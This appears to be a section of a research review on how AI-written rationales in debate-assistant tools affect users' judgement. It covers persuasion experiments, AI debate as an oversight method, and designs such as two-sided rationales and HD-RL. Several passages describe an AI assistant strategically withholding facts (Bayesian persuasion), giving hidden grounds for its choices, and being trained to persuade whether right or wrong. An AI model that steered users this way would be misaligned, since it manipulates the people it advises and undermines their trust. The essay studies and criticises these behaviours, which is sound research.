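The closest evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It used much the same method as the 2025 study of political conversations, except that some participants talked with a human persuader instead of a model. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 across the experiments, shifted opinions by 4.6 points more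 than the debaters did.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the listener and what the model, a better persuader, would have written in their place at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

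The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When held to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. An assistant can't give a debater this advantage, since she still has to deliver the arguments herself. The comparison also favours the models in one respect, because competitive debaters train to speak aloud against an opponent, and here they typed to a stranger with no opponent.

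Training an assistant only on audiences' reactions would do little to make it recommend accurate arguments. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. But five to ten months later, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

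### What "misleading" can mean without a right answer

If there is no right choice between the two flu-vaccination arguments, a rationale can't mislead the debater into choosing the wrong one, but it could still mislead her in other ways. The table lists four, each with an invented sentence that recommends Argument 1, the one about bodily autonomy.

| Fault | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
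| False statement | "Courts have always struck down compulsory vaccination." | Look it up |
| Misdescription of the rejected argument | "Argument 2 claims that flu vaccines are unsafe." | Reread Argument 2 |
| Hidden grounds | "I chose Argument 1 for its clear principle," from a model that picks whichever argument comes first | Swap the arguments and ask again |
| Pressure | "No serious debater would use Argument 2." | See whether the sentence would work equally well against Argument 1 |

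#### False statements

The rationale that Elaraby and colleagues accepted as valid contains almost nothing to fact-check, because its central claim is a judgement. Its main weakness is that it doesn't mention a problem with Argument 1, and this omission could mislead a debater. Argument 1 says that the state should not intervene "regardless of societal harms", so an opponent can reply that the speaker has just conceded the harms. A debater would want to know that before choosing the argument.

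Bayesian persuasion is a theory from economics about how someone can persuade by choosing which facts to reveal. The persuader commits to a rule for what to disclose, and the other person knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions from it. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies this theory to language models.

Suppose a debater faces ten debates. Argument 1 would work better with the audience in three of them and Argument 2 in seven, but she doesn't know which are which. Without help, she uses Argument 2 every time and is right seven times. An assistant can identify the better argument in each debate, but its objective is to get her to use Argument 1 as often as possible. In four of the seven debates where Argument 2 is better, it reveals Argument 1's fatal weakness. In the other six, it recommends Argument 1 without mentioning any weaknesses.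 Argument 1 is better in three of those six, so the odds are even, and she follows the recommendation.

She now uses Argument 1 six times, compared with three if the assistant had told her everything. The assistant has said nothing false and she has reasoned correctly throughout, but she is still right only seven times out of ten, the same as without the advice. Full disclosure would have made her right every time.

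Cheng and You found that stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were better at this sort of strategic persuasion, and that training made even a small Llama model much better at it. The models were persuading another model, so the gains may not carry over to people.

#### Misdescription

Misdescription is the most useful of the four tests for argument ranking because it requires only the two arguments on the screen, with no ground truth. The rationale about autonomous cars fails this test, and the flu-vaccination rationale barely passes. Its description of Argument 2 as pointing to "potential negative consequences" is accurate but leaves out the specific worry about distrust of medicine, which can make the argument sound weaker than it is.

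#### Hidden grounds

If the model chose Argument 1 because it came first, the principle in the rationale played no part in the choice. The debater can still get a good reason from the rationale if she treats it as a suggestion and weighs the principle herself. But it misleads her if she takes it as a sign that the model competently compared the two arguments and preferred one because of the principle. This matters more when there is no ground truth, because the model's judgement is then most of what the tool offers.

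The hidden reasons behind a recommendation could also serve the interests of someone other than the user. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could give one side an advantage in public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A recommendation tool could do this less visibly by favouring one kind of argument and giving a different respectable reason each time.

#### Pressure

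"No serious debater would use Argument 2" pressures the debater through embarrassment without showing that Argument 2 is weak, and the same sentence would work just as well against Argument 1. Other people's opinions can be relevant evidence, however. "Most audiences prefer arguments from principle," if true, is useful to a debater who has to win over an audience.

The flu-vaccination rationale contains no obvious falsehood, misdescription or pressure, and only further tests on the model could reveal hidden grounds. But it leaves out the strongest objection to the argument it recommends, and checking each sentence wouldn't reveal this omission.

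### How one-sided reasons shift judgement

People might fill in missing considerations themselves, at least on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* tested a similar idea with commonsense questions, on which nearly everyone is an expert. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o's rationale against it was that many people share their bedrooms.

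Five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) in each condition. The study used 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, with one right and one wrong answer to each. These are the average ratings, with the gap between right and wrong answers worked out from them:

| Rationale shown | Social: right | Social: wrong | Gap | General: right | General: wrong | Gap |
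|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Rationales in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible, as expected, but made right answers seem less plausible. The researchers suggest that when readers see an argument that something obvious is "plausible", they conclude that it is only plausible. Every kind of rationale narrowed the gap in perceived plausibility between right and wrong answers, including two-sided rationales, which had been associated with better judgements on the exam problems.

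The "none" row is the least reliable because its ratings came from an earlier study with different raters. Ratings near the top of the scale also have more room to fall than to rise. Neither problem affects the comparison between rationales for and against the same answer, which shows that the reasons themselves influenced people's ratings.

Reasons against an answer had the larger effect, lowering the ratings of right answers by more than a point. If the same is true of arguments, the criticism in Elaraby and colleagues' two-plus-two prompt could be most harmful when the rejected argument is good.

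### When persuasiveness helps

The strongest case for persuasive models comes from experiments in which two models argue against each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. In a debate, two models that had the story defended different answers for three rounds, and then the judge chose. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and answered the judge's questions. Both formats were limited to 900 words, and a tool marked which quotations came from the story.

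| Judges | Accuracy with no help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, mostly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants, who had no opponent, became more persuasive.

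The earlier formula for accuracy helps explain this. If a consultant always persuades the judge, the judge accepts every wrong answer as well as every right one, so accuracy drops to 50% when half the answers are wrong. In a debate, the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers can't rise together, because accepting one debater's answer means rejecting the other's. If both debaters become equally more persuasive, the extra skill cancels out, leaving any advantage that comes from defending the truth.

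Khan and colleagues measured this advantage with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If defending the right answer is worth *t* rating points to otherwise equal debaters, then

chance that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−t/400))

The right answer wins half the time with no advantage, 64% of the time with a 100-point advantage, and 76% of the time with a 200-point advantage. In the experiment, the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

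Much of that advantage probably depended on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotes. In consultancy, it was most often because they had failed to get the key quotes from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

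The 10-point advantage over consultancy may overstate what an ordinary user would gain from a second model. A debate assistant chooses which argument to defend, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls "open consultancy". If it usually chooses well, a user who follows its advice already does better than one whose consultant is wrong half the time. The two setups are otherwise similar, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also treats a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer as a case of consultancy.

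### Later tests of debate

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied disputed claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. They asked 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. The advantage of debate over consultancy was clear among people with mainstream views (15.2 points) but not statistically significant among sceptics (4.7 points).

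A single adviser did the most harm when it argued against someone who was right. In the 140 consultancy sessions of this kind, people kept their correct answer only 49.3% of the time. People were more likely to switch when the adviser was right and they were wrong, and 74.7% of them did.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. Nobody had access to a hidden text. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. This is weaker evidence for debate than it seems, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other. If so, the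 final difference of 9 points is only a little larger than its standard error. Accuracy after debate was also not far above guessing.

Results with model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that when the two models worked step by step towards agreement instead of debating, the weakest model judges did 6.3% better on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse. Debate also has limits when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate was the most successful of four supervision methods, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

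Debate did not always help in the studies that Carro and colleagues cite. In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts. In a 2024 study, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no extra information. In a 2026 study, it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An opponent is therefore most useful when it knows something the judge doesn't and can show it to the judge.

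### What a one-sided assistant lacks

All of these experiments used questions with right answers, so the truth could give one side an advantage. Neither side has that advantage when the choice is between the two flu-vaccination arguments, so debaters could not learn from a debate between models which argument is better. Two equally skilled models might leave the debaters who listened to them divided.

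It could still give her what the one-sided rationale left out. A model defending Argument 2 would have a strong reason to point out the concession in Argument 1 about harms to society. It would restate the worry about distrust of medicine in full and object if the other model misdescribed that worry. It might also raise the question of who the audience is, since the answer could decide the matter in favour of Argument 2. The exchange probably couldn't expose hidden grounds, because each model would be defending an assigned argument. Two copies of the same model might also overlook the same objection.

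The two-plus-two prompt doesn't supply any of this, even though half of the rationale is about the rejected argument. The same model chooses one argument and criticises the other, and nothing answers its criticism. The debater may then first hear the best reply to her argument from her opponent, when it is too late to switch to the other argument.

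## Designs that improve the user's judgement

The simplest remedy for a one-sided rationale is to add the other side's reasons. Designers can also give users material to check, slow them down, or train the model on how people decide. A good design should raise discernment, which is how much more often users accept right answers than wrong ones.

### Reasons on both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each person saw 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection that people had written using Wikipedia to try to fool others.

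One group read a one-sided rationale generated by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), which contained a verdict on whether the claim was true and the reasons for it. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Another group read a two-sided rationale, which Si and colleagues call a contrastive explanation. It consisted of two texts side by side, one supporting the claim and one opposing it, with no overall verdict. The other groups saw ten Wikipedia passages, the passages plus the one-sided rationale, or only the claim.

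| Shown with the claim | Correct judgements where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct judgements where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided rationale | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided rationale | 73% | 56% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided rationale | 87% | 43% |

Users' accuracy was 21 points higher with the two-sided rationale than with the one-sided one when ChatGPT was wrong, and 14 points lower when it was right. Both differences are significant. On these figures, two-sided rationales produce more correct judgements only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. This threshold is close to the 64% calculated from Palod and colleagues' two-sided condition. At ChatGPT's actual accuracy of 78%, two-sided rationales are worth using only if accepting a wrong verdict is more than about 2.4 times as bad as failing to accept a correct one.

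Some of the loss may come from leaving out the verdict rather than from adding the second side. People who read the one-sided rationale could copy ChatGPT's answer, while people who read both sides had to work out which was better. Adding a group that saw both sides and the verdict would have separated the two effects.

When people explained their decisions, 41.8% of their comments on two-sided rationales compared the strength of the sides. In another 26.9%, they had noticed that both texts supported the same answer, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue the side it had been given. A reader needs no knowledge of astronomy to reject the text against one true claim, which was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued that proposals for future missions meant more than one spacecraft had already been there, and that Neptune's 14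 moons contradicted "more than 13".

Two-sided rationales helped partly because the model argued badly for the wrong side. I suspect this is the weak point of the design, because a newer model would argue better. A developer who had both texts refined until they were convincing would also remove the mistakes that readers were using. Even in 2023, readers could have caught some mistakes only by looking up the facts. For example, ChatGPT defended a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by inventing his place in the all-time rankings.

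### Material to check

People did about as well with the passages as with the two-sided rationale when ChatGPT was wrong, and somewhat better when it was right, though neither difference was significant. But they took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with 1.0 minute with a one-sided rationale.

Most chatbots offer links instead of passages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links on 308 people, who answered factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers chose Theta's answers, half of which were right, and had ChatGPT write rationales for them. Each answer came with a rationale, three links to sources, both or neither.

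| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discernment is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers were tempting. The rationale raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

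Sources alone gave the best discernment, but they aren't necessarily the best choice for every model. Adding a rationale to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7 points. If those increases held for a better model, the combination would produce more correct answers than sources alone whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time. People would also accept more of the model's mistakes.

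People also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Without sources, responses with rationales averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. With sources, the averages were 5.99 and 5.44. A developer who used the ratings to improve rationales that lacked sources would therefore have learned almost nothing from them about which rationales supported wrong answers.

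Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on any of the links. When people did click, they spent about twice as long on the question, and they were right more often when Theta was wrong (37.0% compared with 24.2%). Careful people are probably more likely to click, which may explain part of that difference. All the sources in the experiment were real and relevant, but Kim and colleagues warn that bad ones might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

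#### Contradictions as a warning

Three of the twelve rationales for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but also listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory rationales and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions were accidental and appeared in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.

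Kim and colleagues suggest software that finds contradictions and highlights them for the user. That would be a better use of a critic than the usual refinement loop, where the model would repair the rationale but might leave the answer wrong. The population figures in the example are more useful to a reader than a smoother text without them.

#### Evidence on the same screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, let people read evidence without following a link. In their study, which also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis, 208 people assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. They could click to open two evidence documents on the same page, and they chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

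One group read a rationale that only restated the verdict. Another group read a rationale for the verdict, and the third read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

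The differences between the groups were not significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that rationales need not increase overreliance when people have the evidence. This is encouraging, but each percentage for wrong verdicts comes from fewer than 300 decisions, so by a rough calculation the study could have missed a rise of 10 percentage points. Every group also had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence protected people. The rationales didn't improve discernment.

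In Si and colleagues' study, when ChatGPT was wrong, people judged 54% of claims correctly with the passages alone and 43% when a one-sided rationale was added. With 16 people per group, that difference could easily be chance. If it is real, the amount of reading may explain it. The ten Wikipedia passages came to nearly 1,900 words, and a tired reader might rely on the rationale instead. Warren and colleagues gave people two documents, with rationales that identified the relevant parts. For a claim that a windmill can never repay the energy spent on building it, the rationale quoted a sentence saying that a windmill on a good site could do so "in three years or less", and a reader could check that sentence in the document.

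Most people (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. But rationales made people read less. In the group without a rationale, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Warren and colleagues point out that a rationale could cherry-pick its quotations, which readers would find harder to notice in longer documents.

The researchers had also left out the sources' names so that people's opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results. Some participants then looked for other signs of quality and treated statistics as a mark of a respectable source. A real tool should name its sources, or it may teach people to trust any text with numbers in it.

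A debate assistant has an advantage here because its main evidence is two short arguments. It can show them beside the rationale and link each claim about Argument 2 to the words it describes. This takes almost no effort and would have exposed the misreading in the autonomous-cars rationale.

### Warnings and friction

A developer can also leave the rationale as it is and try to make users more careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of doing this with 400 people. They answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again.

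One group saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the advice. A second saw highlights on the words that the model had been least certain of when it wrote them. A third got an implicit answer, which guided them towards a solution without giving it. The control group got ordinary advice.

The interventions reduced overreliance but also made people ignore good advice, so they generally didn't improve judgement overall. Only the disclaimer did, and only on the LSAT questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people think worse of the advice. Implicit answers made people better at relying on themselves when they should, but took significantly longer to work through.

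A warning may make the user less likely to follow the model's advice, by the same amount whether the advice is good or bad. If the model is usually right, such a warning lowers her accuracy, and it helps her only if mistakes from following bad advice are especially harmful.

The earlier results with LSAT questions may help explain why the disclaimer worked on them. Someone who rereads the passage after a warning can find the answer there, but someone who looks again at a jar of jellybeans still can't count them. This explanation is only a guess, since Bo and colleagues used just two questions of each kind. They also found that, in some contexts, people grew more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to whether the warning has worked.

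### Training rationales on people's decisions

All of these designs leave the model's way of explaining unchanged. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces HD-RL, a method that trains the model by rewarding it for explanations that should lead people to correct decisions.

The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a short post. The researchers took 2,260 Reddit posts written before ChatGPT's release, then had GPT-5.4 summarise each one and write a new post from the summary. The explanations were lists of hints, all beginning "Look for", that pointed to features such as long paragraphs or colloquial phrases. They never gave a verdict, and the reader had to decide what those features meant.

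#### The simulator

Three leading models wrote hints for 2,712 of the posts. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with these hints and learnt the right answer after each one. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

The wording of the hints may explain this. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. That phrase fits both a hint to look for informal, emotional language, which suggests a human author, and a hint to look for neatly balanced emotions, which suggests a machine. On AI-written posts, volunteers were right 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed to features that people associate with machines, but only 37.3% of the time when the hints pointed to human features.

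The researchers then trained a simulator to predict how people would respond to any post and set of hints. Qwen 3.6, an open model, converts both into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each use this list to estimate the chance that a person will answer "AI", and the simulator averages their estimates. Training only the small networks, and not Qwen, reduces the risk of overfitting, in which a system memorises its training examples instead of learning a pattern.

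The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on posts it hadn't seen, compared with 60.8% for a version that saw only the post. So the hints did affect people's answers, and the simulator had learnt something about how. Shu and colleagues say this is near the maximum possible accuracy, which they estimate at 72.9% by always predicting the majority response to each post and set of hints. But each combination had only about four responses, and with so few, even answers chosen by coin toss would match their own group's majority about 69% of the time. Allowing for this, the maximum should be nearer 67%, which makes the simulator's 71.0% hard to explain. The experiment with new participants is better evidence that the method works.

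#### The reward

To train the model that writes hints, the researchers have it produce eight sets for each post. The simulator estimates q, the chance that a person who reads a given set will answer correctly, and the set earns

reward = max(1 + ln q, −5)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Chance of a correct decision (q) | ln q | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.895 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
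| 0.1 | −2.303 | −1.303 |

Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61 to the reward, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.59. If the reward were just q, both steps would add 0.4. The logarithm therefore gives the most reward for improving hints that would mislead nearly everyone. The floor of −5 applies only when q is below about 0.0025 and stops a single extreme prediction from dominating the training.

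The training then compares the eight sets by subtracting the group's average reward from each set's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. With only the three sets in the table, the results would be 1.00, 0.37 and −1.37. The model becomes more likely to write hints like those in the first set, slightly more likely to write hints like those in the second, and less likely to write hints like those in the third. Two small penalties discourage the model from writing long hints and from drifting too far from the original model.

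The right answer affects training only through q. If a developer replaced "the chance that the person answers correctly" with "the chance that the person accepts the model's answer", the same procedure would train the model to persuade, whether its answer was right or wrong.

#### The final experiment

The researchers tested the trained model on 693 new participants, who made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. They compared it with three other versions of Qwen 3.6, each trained on a different signal. These are people's estimated accuracies, adjusted for differences between posts and participants:

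| What the training rewarded | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions predicted from human data (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Correct decisions predicted from a model's imitation of people | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own correct verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| A model judge's preference between hints | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

HD-RL beat the best alternative by 8.6 points (p = 0.001). That is the fair comparison, not the larger rise from 51.3%, because the earlier figure comes from different posts, different people and hints by other models.

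Hints chosen by a model judge did worst, leaving people's performance close to chance. The judge had been told to pick the more useful explanation, but for 83.6% of the AI posts it picked hints that pointed to human features. This supports the earlier doubts about letting a model judge select rationales.

In the third row, the model trained to reach the right verdict could recognise AI writing but couldn't help people recognise it. It was right about 85.7% of test posts, while people who read its hints were right only 54.6% of the time.

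The model in that row was right 85.7% of the time, so people might do better by simply reading its verdict. Shu and colleagues left verdicts out so that people would examine the post themselves, but they didn't test a group that saw a verdict or a group that saw no hints. So we don't know how much accuracy their format loses, or whether any of the four sets of hints is better than none.

The hints may also work partly by giving away the answer. The HD-RL hint for one AI post was to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals", which almost tells the reader that an AI wrote it. People may have learnt to judge by the tone of the hints rather than by the post. Researchers could test this by removing the hints afterwards and checking whether people had become any better at the task.

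The group sizes, which ranged from 119 to 230 people, are another reason for caution. Differences this large would almost never happen if people were equally likely to be assigned to each group. The researchers may have assigned people unevenly on purpose, which would be harmless. But if more people dropped out of some groups than others, those who stayed may not be comparable.

### Rewards without a right answer

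HD-RL requires information about who wrote each post. Feedback on an adviser's record, which helped people ignore advisers that were always wrong, likewise requires information about who gave the advice. Neither method can be used to choose between the two flu-vaccination arguments.

A developer could use the annotators' majority view as the right answer, but the model would then learn to move debaters towards the majority. If a debater preferred Argument 2 because her audience was full of nurses, her preference would count as a mistake to correct.

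It seems more promising to look for smaller questions within the task that do have answers. Sun distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its utility, which is whether it helps users achieve their goal. A debater's goal includes knowing the content of both arguments. A developer could test whether a rationale helps with this by having people read it without the arguments and then answer questions about the rejected argument.

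For the autonomous-cars example, one question could be whether Argument 2 presents job losses as a serious harm. It doesn't, but most people who read only the two-plus-two rationale would probably say that it does. A simulator could learn to predict such answers, and the same formula would set the reward. If 30% of readers would answer correctly, the rationale would earn −0.20, and if 80% would, it would earn 0.78. Misdescribing the rejected argument would then reduce the model's reward, whichever argument it had chosen.

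A rationale can describe the rejected argument fairly and still mislead. The flu-vaccination rationale is mostly fair in this way, but it hides a weakness in the argument it recommends. Designers could also ask users what Argument 1 concedes to an opponent, and check the answers against its text. A debater who can answer both questions may still choose badly, but she will at least understand the options.

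A model trained with such a reward might learn to answer the expected questions and neglect everything else, so developers would have to vary the questions. Someone also has to write them, and deciding which weakness matters most is partly a matter of judgement. Shu and colleagues tested their method only on a task with known answers, so it is unclear whether it would work with questions like these.

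Checking the model's consistency takes less work because it needs no labels or training. The tool can ask for a recommendation twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and withhold it if the choice changes. A stable choice may still be a bad one, but the check stops the tool from giving confident reasons for a choice that depended on the order.

### Persuasion on request and persuasion of the user

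A balanced essay is no use to a debater who asks for a speech in favour of Argument 1. The rules that AI companies publish for their models allow one-sided text in such cases, but restrict how the models may influence the people they talk to.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec permit general persuasive writing, including political advocacy, but rule out help designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. They also prohibit the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints.

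Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, so arguing a side or writing persuasively at the user's request doesn't count as lying. But Claude must not manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic revises the document, so the wording may change.

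A debate assistant's rationale falls between the two cases. The developer has asked for "convincing reasoning", so the model may treat it as persuasive writing on request. The debater asked which argument to use, so it looks like sincere advice to her. She never sees the developer's prompt and can't infer it from the rationale. The flu-vaccination rationale would read the same whether the model had weighed both arguments carefully or had only followed an instruction to defend its choice.

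Users may not suspect that a model's explanation can differ from how it reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked what they thought of its explanations. Nine thought at least some of the explanations were more or less faithful accounts of how ChatGPT had reached its answer. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this idea.

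The developer can tell users that a rationale was written to persuade them. A heading such as "The case for Argument 1, written to convince you" would be honest, and the tool could put the case for Argument 2 under a matching heading. Such labels need testing with users, since they might work like a general warning and make people distrust good and bad rationales alike. The developer can also easily apply Anthropic's disclosure test to her own prompt. If she would rather the debater didn't see the words "convincing reasoning" beside the recommendation, she should probably change the prompt.
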